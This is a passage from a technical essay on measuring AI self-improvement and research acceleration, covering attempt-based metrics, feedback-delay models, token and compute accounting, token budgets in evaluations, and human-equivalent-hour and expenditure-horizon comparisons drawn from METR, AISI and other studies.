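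Holding k constant fixes the number of attempts, but the effort per attempt can still vary. Zhang and colleagues describe imp@k as a measure under a fixed computational budget, but that description is accurate only if both meta agents use about the same amount of computation per iteration. A meta agent that consults a long memory before each change may well use more.

The result can also depend on k. In separate runs of 200 iterations, in which the meta agent could also change, agents from earlier runs reached a score of 0.64 and the initial agents reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The initial agents had evidently caught up. These runs differ from the imp@50 experiment in both length and method, so they don't show which difference mattered, but they are a reason to report the metric for several values of k.

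Improvement@k could directly test for acceleration per iteration. Researchers would save the meta agent at several points in a run and measure improvement@k for each saved version, using the same starting task agent and the same k. If the results kept rising, the meta agent would be getting better at improving agents, not just accumulating improvements. *Hyperagents* compares the initial meta agents with later ones, which shows a rise but not whether it continues.

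### What sets the number of iterations per hour

The pace of a run can change without any change in the agent. Suppose an iteration takes half an hour. One machine completes 50 iterations in 25 hours, and each version can build on all the earlier ones. Ten machines complete 50 iterations in two and a half hours, but they run in five batches, and versions in the same batch can't build on each other. The longest possible sequence of changes that build on each other drops from 50 to five. The gain per iteration will probably fall, but the gain per hour will rise unless the total gain drops by at least 90%.

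The results from Wang and colleagues involve a similar trade-off. Parallel sampling can run its five attempts at the same time, but sequential refinement must run them one after another. If all attempts take equally long and enough machines are available, parallel sampling reaches 82.0% in the time of one attempt, while sequential refinement takes five times as long to reach 87.1%. Sequential refinement therefore scores higher for the same number of attempts, but parallel sampling is the better choice when the deadline is short.

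Faster inference also raises the pace, but it shortens only the time the model spends producing output. Suppose an iteration takes 50 minutes, 30 for the model and 20 for experiments. Doubling the model's speed cuts the iteration to 35 minutes and allows 43% more iterations per hour. Even an instantaneous model would leave 20 minutes of experiments, so the pace could reach at most 2.5 times the original. If experiments took 45 of the 50 minutes, the largest possible increase would be 11%.

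A rise in the gain per hour may come from a provider's new servers or a shorter queue for chips. Telling these causes apart requires a log that records separate times for running the model, running experiments and waiting.

A run may also use fewer hours than it is allowed. *1GC-7RC* (2026) tested coding agents on seven machine-learning problems, with one graphics card and a time limit. Most agents typically used all their time, but OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT 5.5 often stopped early and used about half its time on average. Its gain per hour used was therefore about twice its gain per hour allowed. Hours used are the better denominator for a rate of progress, though hours allowed matter more to someone deciding how long to reserve a machine.

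### The delay before a gain feeds back

An agent that changes only its harness can use an improvement as soon as the test ends. But when developers use AI to build the next AI model, an improvement may have to go through training, evaluation and deployment before it helps with further research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this delay mathematically.

In the model, capability grows at a rate that depends on baseline research productivity, the increasing difficulty of further progress, and AI's help with research. That help depends on how capable AI was a time τ earlier, where τ is the whole delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity.

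Burtsev asks whether the effect of a small extra improvement grows or fades over successive development cycles. Let g be the proportional boost to research productivity from one more unit of capability, after any losses in the development process. Let σ be the proportional fall in productivity because the next unit is harder to achieve. The effect grows if the reproduction number, R_AI = g/σ, exceeds 1 and fades if it is below 1.

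The rate at which the effect grows, λ, satisfies

λ + vσ = vg e^(−λτ)

where v is the current pace of progress. Dividing by vσ gives 1 + λ/(vσ) = R_AI e^(−λτ). As research gets faster, the term λ/(vσ) shrinks towards zero, and the growth rate approaches

λ = ln(R_AI)/τ

This restates the identity from the start of the section, with the logarithm of R_AI as the growth per development cycle and 1/τ as the number of cycles per unit of time.

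The delay limits the gains from faster research. Suppose R_AI is 1.5, the delay is six months and vσ is 0.1 per month. The effect of an improvement then doubles in about 25 months. Making research ten times as fast reduces the doubling time to 12 months, but another tenfold increase reduces it only to 10.4, and no amount of extra speed can bring it below 10.3. Once vσ is 1 per month, halving the delay is far more effective, as it cuts the doubling time from 12 months to less than 7.

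Rapid progress over calendar time therefore does not prove self-amplification. More chips or more researchers can raise v while R_AI stays below 1, and a system with an R_AI just above 1 may amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice. For this reason, Burtsev recommends estimating the feedback and the growing difficulty over successive development cycles rather than from the slope of a benchmark curve. In this model, one needs to count cycles to tell whether feedback sustains itself, and to measure wall-clock time to tell how soon its effects arrive.

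The model does not establish which side of the threshold current AI development is on. Burtsev presents the numerical scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. Self-amplification can also be temporary, because σ rises as opportunities within one research approach run out, which may push R_AI back below 1.

### Agents and experts with the same hours

Measuring effort in wall-clock time makes it possible to give agents and people the same budget. RE-Bench (2024), a set of AI research tasks, is an early example. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that agents of that period did better than human experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones.

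The human participants in RE-Bench could use language models, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post on a different benchmark, so the human curve did not represent unaided work. Where the curves cross also depends on the speed of the machines. If an agent's model and experiments ran twice as fast, the agent would reach each score in half the time and people would need longer to overtake it, even though the agent would gain no more from each iteration.

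METR explains such crossings with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement finds those quickly and then has little left to find. A second run mostly finds the same ones, so doubling the effort less than doubles the gain. According to this model, an agent's performance relative to people depends on how much work agents have already done on the problem, but not on how much people have done.

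Dividing a time budget into several attempts can reverse a comparison. Let p(t) be the chance that one attempt lasting t hours succeeds. If k independent attempts share T hours equally, and a test can recognise a success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p(T/k))^k

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time in two hours and 50% of the time in eight, while a person succeeds 5% of the time in two hours and 60% in eight. With one eight-hour attempt each, the person leads by 60% to 50%. With four two-hour attempts each, the chance of at least one success is 76% for the agent and 19% for the person. The agent could also run its four attempts in parallel and finish in two hours of wall-clock time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so the agent would benefit less from repeated attempts if it kept making the same mistakes.

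A time budget therefore needs to specify the number of attempts and whether the hours are wall-clock time or the sum over all attempts. METR's warning about agents that plan around their remaining budget applies here too. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports an experiment in which Malena, an agent for machine-learning engineering, ran under different time limits. Its instructions were almost identical apart from the stated limit and reminders of the time left. At the same elapsed time, its performance varied significantly with the total time allowed, probably because the limit affected how widely it explored.

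In July 2026, METR still considered the crossing pattern a good description of agents, although they had become more capable. In its NanoGPT runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements where the older models had produced only noise, but METR estimated that people overtook them in cost-effectiveness at a budget of $3,000 or less.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes a longer test from 2026. For six days, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on open problems from the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers. It had a computing budget but no scientific help. The agent completed substantial engineering work, but neither of its two papers made substantive progress, and experts rejected both. A rerun of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the crossing point may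 have moved. METR expects that agents' returns will at some stage stop diminishing faster than people's, and the two curves may then not cross.

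## Counting by tokens and compute

A total in tokens or chip-hours depends on what is counted, so two careful people can get totals for the same run that differ several-fold.

### What belongs in the total

A self-improving agent uses tokens to propose changes, test candidates and, if it is deployed, do the work people give it. Experiments that use no tokens should be logged in chip-hours.

The tokens used for everyday work belong in the total if the question is how much compute it takes to get the work done. They need recording either way, because a change to the harness often changes how many are used. An extra page of advice in the instructions gives the agent more to read on every later task, while a change that stops it from repeating commands shortens later tasks.

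A measure of effort should also include the tokens used to test rejected changes. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) defines the cost per successful execution as the cost of all executions divided by the number that succeed, and the same calculation works for changes to an agent. Suppose each test uses 5 million tokens, the first ten tests produce five changes worth keeping, and the last ten produce one. The number of tokens per kept change rises from 10 million to 50 million, but would appear to stay at 5 million in a log that lists only the kept changes.

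The compute used to train the original language model can usually be left out of the total. If the model stays fixed, all of its training happened before the run began, and every version of the agent relies on it equally. Including it would lower the average return but leave the marginal return unchanged. Training does belong in the total if the run retrains the model in each iteration. A switch to a newer model halfway through is harder to handle, because part of the gain comes from the developer's training compute. A token count omits that compute, so the whole gain would be attributed to the agent.

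### Why tokens differ in cost

Providers charge most for output tokens, less for fresh input and least for cached input. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), output costs most because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

The history that agents resend at every step adds up quickly. If a conversation has T turns and each adds m tokens, the model reads m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second and so on, which makes

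m × T(T + 1)/2

tokens in all. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) used this formula to estimate caching in its own runs. With 100 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the model reads about 5 million tokens, although the whole conversation is only 100,000 tokens long. With 200 turns it reads 20 million. An agent that learns to work twice as long on each task therefore reads about four times as many tokens, and its return per token may drop sharply for that reason alone.

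Caching reduces this effect. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* assumed that, compared with reading a fresh token, storing one costs twice as much and reading a stored one costs a tenth as much. At those rates, the 100-turn conversation costs as much as about 700,000 fresh tokens instead of 5 million. For a conversation of two or three turns, storing everything would cost more than it saves.

An agent can also raise its cost while reducing its token count. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) studied agents that shorten their history. It priced cached input at a tenth of the fresh rate and counted everything after a deleted message as fresh, because the stored copy no longer matches. At those prices, reading a cached history of 100,000 tokens costs as much as reading 10,000 fresh ones. If the agent rewrites that history to half its length, its next call reads half as many tokens but costs five times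 as much. Each later call saves the equivalent of 5,000 fresh tokens, so the agent recovers the extra cost after eight more calls. A self-improving agent could easily adopt a change like this, and the run would look more efficient when measured in tokens, whether or not it saved money.

The pricing rule alone can decide which method looks cheaper. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared two policies for managing an agent's history, Drop and Keep, on 103 pairs of runs in a simulated science environment. Pricing the same runs under three rules for cached tokens reversed the ranking of the policies. If a log counts fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output separately, a reader can apply any of these rules later.

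### From tokens to operations

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters does about ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with 10 billion. If a run switches from the larger model to the smaller one to test its candidates, its token count may stay the same while its compute for testing falls by about 90%. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same passage can have different token counts.

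Anyone who knows a model's size can convert its tokens to chip-hours and add them to the chip-hours used for experiments. For example, a model that does 200 billion operations per token needs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to process 10 million uncached tokens. On a chip that does 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, that takes two chip-hours. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so for most agents this conversion is an estimate, and separate counts of tokens and experiment chip-hours are more reliable.

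Counting operations can mislead as well. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared neural network designs by number of parameters, number of operations and speed. Researchers often reported only one of these and assumed that the others would give similar results. But the Universal Transformer and the Switch Transformer ranked differently depending on the measure. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in layer after layer, so it performed well for its number of parameters but needed many operations. The Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters but sends each token through only a small part of them, so it looked poor for its number of parameters and good for its number of operations.

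Fewer operations do not guarantee a faster model either. Some steps cannot start until others finish, and moving numbers in and out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic. But speed also depends on the hardware and the programmers' skill, so Dehghani and colleagues recommended against relying on any single measure.

They also warned that developers can tune a training method to reach a good score quickly, but that it may then level off below a slower method. The same warning applies to self-improvement runs. A method that reaches a given score with half the compute of another may still need more compute than the other to reach a slightly higher score, or may never reach it.

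### What improvement costs in *The RSI Tax*

*The RSI Tax* shows how much the choice of items can matter. In its experiments, agents worked through two series of tasks, each in a fixed order, and each task was scored before the agent could learn from it. One series had 105 tasks on software repositories, and the other had the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The experiments compared six methods on two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, for 2,328 scored tasks in total.

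One method, Static, learned nothing between tasks. ReasoningBank stored lessons from past tasks and looked them up later. EvoSkill wrote and tested reusable skills, while Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrote the harness. The sixth method, Simple Reflection with Notes, was a baseline designed to use little compute. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from its recent failures and revised a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it saw on later tasks. The method did not test whether the new note was better than the old one.

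The note-keeping baseline had the highest accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and task series, and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. On average it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. Its accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher than Static's, and it used 3.6% more tokens.

Most of the difference came from testing. *The RSI Tax* divides the tokens spent on improvement mainly into verification (testing current and candidate versions), exploration (gathering and analysing experience) and writing the change. Verification took 74.8% of these tokens for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI.

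The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Terminal-Bench, with tokens in millions.

| Method | Tasks solved (of 89) | Tokens for tasks | Tokens for improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 62 | 185.6 | 0 | 185.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 62 | 190.3 | 8.6 | 198.9 |
| Simple Reflection with Notes | 70 | 214.4 | 0.3 | 214.7 |
| RRSI | 66 | 187.4 | 418.3 | 605.8 |
| Meta-Harness | 69 | 184.1 | 578.4 | 762.6 |
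| EvoSkill | 64 | 182.3 | 716.5 | 898.7 |

Meta-Harness used 763 million tokens in total, more than three and a half times the note-keeping baseline's 215 million, and solved slightly fewer tasks. It used fewer tokens than the baseline on the tasks themselves, 184 million against 214 million. The rest of its total consisted of 156 million tokens for analysing failures and proposing changes, 211 million for testing the current harness and 212 million for testing candidates.

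The same reversal appears in the number of tokens used per extra task solved. Compared with Static, the baseline solved eight more tasks with 29 million more tokens, or 3.6 million per extra task. Meta-Harness solved seven more with 577 million more tokens, or 82 million per extra task. If the improvement tokens were left out, Meta-Harness would seem to have solved its seven extra tasks while using fewer tokens than Static.

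Over a longer series of tasks, Meta-Harness could eventually make up for the tokens it used on updates. It used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the baseline. If it stopped updating after the 89th task and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would need about 1,600 more tasks for its total to match the baseline's.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the cost figures. The baseline beat Meta-Harness by only one task here, and the paper used only one ordering of the terminal tasks, so another run could easily reverse the ranking. A cost difference of more than three to one is much less likely to disappear.

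Some of the tokens used for testing result from how the paper adapted the methods. The original EvoSkill tests its skills on a fixed set of tasks, but in these experiments the set changed as new tasks arrived, so EvoSkill had to retest its old versions each time. On the series in the table, this retesting alone used 497 million tokens, 2.7 times as many as the tasks themselves. The paper's version of Meta-Harness accepted a change only if it scored higher than the current harness. It once used about 600,000 tokens to test a candidate that could not have been accepted, because the current harness already scored 100%.

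The totals also count cached and uncached tokens equally. Input made up about 98% of the improvement tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, and agents reread much of their input. The gap in tokens may therefore differ from the gap in compute, though the tokens for ordinary tasks also include cached input.

### Spending the budget on more attempts

The tokens used for self-improvement could instead be used for more attempts at the tasks. The unimproved agent could have made about four attempts at each of the 89 tasks with the 763 million tokens that Meta-Harness used. The value of those attempts depends on whether anyone can tell which one succeeded.

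In the experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues used tests to identify successful attempts, and five attempts with the original harness beat harness evolution. They also ran the comparison without tests, so the model had to choose among its own answers. Averaged over three models, a single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks, and choosing among five attempts solved 72.3%. The evolved harness solved 67.4%, so without tests, evolving the harness brought no improvement over a single attempt with the original.

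Unlike extra attempts, an improved harness could help on new tasks with no further compute spent on improving it. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving the harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on another 10 and scoring it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved harnesses both solved 63.2% of those 34 tasks.

These comparisons matched the number of attempts, not tokens. Harness evolution also needs an agent to rewrite the harness. That agent could take up to 500 turns at a time, and its tokens did not count against the five attempts. Evolution therefore probably used more tokens than five independent attempts and still did worse, which strengthens the result.

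The same accounting gap weakens the result in favour of harness changes. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, each method had a budget of 2,000 game actions. One version of the agent kept its harness fixed, while another could write itself notes, skills and tools for each game. With Claude Opus 4.8, the fixed harness scored 43.3 out of 100 and the adaptable one scored 77.5. But writing a tool uses tokens and no game actions, so the adaptable agent may have had a larger token budget.

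On a second set of games, EdgeBench, each method had 12 hours, including any time spent updating the harness. Adapting the harness still raised the average score, but by less, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The games were different, so the stricter time limit may not explain the smaller gain. A comparison on ARC-AGI-3 with equal tokens would show how much of the larger gain there remains.

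### Scores as a function of the token budget

The limit on how many tokens an agent may use per test task also affects how large its gains look. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *More compute, more capability*, which recommends reporting a curve of scores over a range of token budgets instead of a single score.

The technical paper behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Agents could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning tokens but not those used by models that graded answers. The researchers plotted the share of tasks solved against the tokens used so far, so one long attempt shows what the agent had achieved at every smaller budget. As METR's warning about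 budgets implies, this method works only if the agent would have acted the same way with a smaller token limit.

Other evaluations set their limits in turns or hours. To compare these limits with their own, McFadyen and colleagues looked up how many tokens their agents had used by the time such a limit would have stopped them. The same method can convert a limit on a self-improvement run from hours to tokens if the log records both.

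Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget.

Low token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

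The budget also changed how fast AI appeared to be progressing. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. As a result, for the same models and tasks, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, and the horizon's doubling time was more than a third shorter.

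A self-improvement run could show the same effect. Suppose an agent learns to check its work more thoroughly, and now needs 4 million tokens for some tasks it used to fail. The change brings no gain and may lower the score if the limit is 2.5 million tokens per task, but it looks like a clear improvement if the limit is 50 million. If researchers raise the limit partway through a run, the score can jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

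Higher token budgets also bring diminishing returns. In another study of cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, which produces the straight line on a logarithmic axis described earlier.

### Counting only the compute for experiments

METR's note on measures of ability describes two ways to reduce such a curve to one number. An evaluator can fix the expenditure and report the score, or fix a score and report the least expenditure that reaches it. The second method works only if the agent can reach that score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used both methods on the same runs and found two very different trends.

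TasteVal uses eight open-ended problems in AI research to measure how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which decides what experiments to run but writes no code. A separate agent, the Coder, carries them out and is the same for every Researcher. Each run can use one H100, a common AI chip, for 40 hours within a 120-hour period. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline.

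Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much compute the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores at a fixed budget, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) but a performance multiplier of only 1.14. The trends differed even more. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in pace.

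The two results are compatible because scores rise slowly late in a run. An agent that finishes slightly ahead may therefore have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, an agent whose efficiency doubles at regular intervals will gain the same number of points each time. Its progress then looks exponential when measured in chip-hours and linear when measured in points.

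The compute multiplier doesn't count the tokens that the Researcher and the Coder use. A Researcher can keep thinking while the chip is idle, limited only by the 120 hours. This omission matters because thinking can replace experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, with the same chip-hours available. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that had to write 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at the highest setting, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

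This complicates the three-month doubling time. Nearly all the reasoning models ran at their highest setting without a token limit. If newer models also use more tokens, some of the rise in the compute multiplier comes from that rather than from better judgement per token. Repeating the comparison with a fixed number of Researcher tokens would show how much.

Tokens are a substantial part of the cost. At the $2.50 per chip-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, 40 chip-hours cost $100, while an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a single agent that did its own coding. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, about the same as the 0.84 it had with the separate Coder, but it spent only about half as much on model use. Measured by chip-hours alone, the two arrangements would look about equally efficient.

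Leaving out tokens makes sense for a lab that has plenty of them but too few chips for experiments. Even then, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time with half as many chips. TasteVal runs one experiment at a time, so each can build on the last.

This measure leaves out the human experts' thinking too. They worked a median of 67 hours per run, but the compute multiplier counts only the hours when the chip was busy.

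## Counting by human-equivalent labour and by money

Suppose an agent writes a program using $300 of tokens and chip time, and an engineer who earns $150 an hour spends three hours directing it and checking the result. The engineer would have needed 40 hours to write the same program without the agent, so the agent's output amounts to 40 human-equivalent hours. But without the agent, the engineer might have settled for a simpler program that takes 10 hours to write, in which case the agent saved only seven hours. Converting the agent's cost into labour at the engineer's wage gives two hours.

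All three figures could be taken for human-equivalent labour, although the largest is twenty times the smallest. The 40 hours measure the agent's output, and the seven hours measure the benefit to the engineer. Only the two hours measure what the agent consumed, and they are a sum of money expressed in hours.

### Hours for the same output and hours saved

In February 2026, METR compared how long its staff spent on work using AI with how long the work would have taken without it. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR measured the time people actually spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent, depending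 on the person.

METR considers these ratios a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, partly because people give agents jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code submissions, such jobs made up about 47% of the hours one person would have needed without AI. People also use agents mainly for work where they expect agents to help. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding, but no faster during four hours of meetings, is only 2.5 times as productive over the day.

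Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated that in the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained work that would take at least 24 hours unassisted, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could have done that work alone in a day, so the estimate cannot be the time these contributors would otherwise have spent. Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the time saved. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of three models' estimates for a typical submission was 2.5 times the lowest.

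The choice of tasks biases such comparisons. METR explained in May 2026 that the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI understates the gain in value, while the speed-up on the tasks they do now overstates it. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding five times as fast. The old week's work now takes 24 hours, a speed-up of 1.7. If the engineer still codes for 20 hours a week, the new week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.

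A formula that METR used in July 2026 gives the gain in value:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes g^β, and the engineer still divides the week the same way. The gain is then the square root of 5, or about 2.2. Someone who estimated how many hours the new week's work would take without AI would credit AI with tripling the engineer's output, although the value of that output had little more than doubled.

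Directly measuring the hours saved requires an experiment, and METR found in February 2026 that participants' selection of tasks and poor compliance made such experiments difficult. Giving everyone the same task avoids the selection problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a METR pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI.

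### Why human-equivalent hours cannot show acceleration

Human-equivalent hours become circular when they serve as the unit of effort. Let s_H(h) be the score a person reaches after h hours, and s_A(x) the score an agent reaches after spending x. METR defines the agent's human-equivalent expenditure as

h = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

The agent's human-equivalent hours, h, are the hours at which the human curve reaches the agent's score, so s_A(x) = s_H(h). A graph of the agent's score against h is therefore the human curve. The marginal return is the slope of that curve, s_H′(h), which contains no information about how the agent's own returns are changing.

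In the invented run, each percentage point counts as four human-equivalent hours, so a gain of 10 points counts as 40 hours and a gain of 8 points as 32. The return therefore stays at 0.25 points per human-equivalent hour, however quickly or slowly the agent improves. If each point had taken people longer than the last, the agent would have appeared to slow down, as would every other agent scored this way.

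The same thing happens on a METR chart of task length against cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord pointed out that the human line is nearly straight because human performance defines the vertical axis. An eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task.

Human-equivalent hours can still measure the gain if they are divided by something the agent consumed. This removes the circularity, but the trend then depends partly on how long each further gain would take a person. Suppose an agent spends $100 on each of three successive points, which would take a person 10, 20 and 40 hours. Its return is constant in points per dollar but quadruples in human-equivalent hours per dollar, because each point would take a person twice as long as the last. Whether that counts as acceleration depends on the scale used for the gain, as with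 percentages and log-odds.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to estimate the human hours from the agent's code without looking at the score. The return per hour can then vary, and it shows how much progress the agent gets from changes that would be a given difficulty for people. It still leaves out the resources the agent used to find those changes.

### Why human hours differ in difficulty

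METR's time horizon, like AISI's, measures task length in human working time, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. A one-hour horizon therefore describes the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works on them.

The baseline form of the method assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the human time doubles:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the model's ability, and β is the rate at which tasks get harder as they get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 software tasks and 26 models. It replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which could be steep for some task lengths and flat for others.

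The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take a person 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 5. A model's 50% horizon is the time at which f(log₂ t) equals α/β, so where f is flat, a small rise in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

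This can create a false trend in a self-improvement run. If an agent's ability rose steadily, its horizon would grow quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then more slowly. Its progress would seem to have slowed, although only the conversion from ability to human time had changed.

On tasks not used for fitting, the flexible models predicted success better than the baseline on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, though the differences for most individual AI models were inconclusive. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of ability on a suitable scale, the estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

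The human times are uncertain too. METR typically had about four people attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, but it had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. The forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so horizons are more reliable for comparing growth rates than for crediting an agent with a number of hours.

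They also apply only to the kind of work in the test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, warns that its fitted horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and type of task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One added task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. An hour of that work is evidently harder for AI than an hour of coding.

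Adding up human-equivalent hours also assumes that one hour can replace another. A total of 1,000 hours could mean 1,000 one-hour repairs or one six-month research project. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises standard economic models of research for a similar assumption, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and the same objection applies to treating many hours of easy work by agents as equivalent to a few hours of difficult work.

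### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents and people by the money each spends. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. If the curves cross more than once, the horizon is the last crossing, which METR's note on measures of ability writes as

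sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

or the largest budget at which the agent's score is at least as high as the person's. Because both curves use the money actually spent, the measure avoids the circularity of human-equivalent hours.

METR prefers money to time because an AI company has to decide whether to spend its next dollar on people or on agents. Measuring in money can also include the cost of chips used for experiments, which METR's cost curves for RE-Bench had left out. Dividing a sum of money by a wage converts it back into hours, but the result is awkward to interpret. At $150 an hour, $3,300 equals 22 hours of labour, even if the agent spent most of the money renting chips.

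#### What people spend on a 1% improvement

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, whose rules fix the chips (eight H100s) and the standard the trained model must reach. By April 2026, contributors had set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the human labour involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. One record took 5 hours for a 1.3% improvement, while another took 16 hours for 0.3%, which is about 14 times as much work per percentage point.

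METR then had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code, timing logs and discussion. The estimates averaged 10 hours per 1% improvement, but they were too low for the six records with known hours. One estimate was about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40, mostly spent on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of the contributors' total to the model's. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

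That correction rests on only six records, and its 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62 would by itself allow a human cost anywhere between about $1,600 and $3,900 per 1%. Some costs are also missing, such as the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent during the year thinking about the speedrun and discussing it. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported.

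METR also left out what people spent on chips, although it counted this for the agents. This omission probably matters less, because including the chips would raise the human cost by less than a tenth. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, or roughly $300 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labour.

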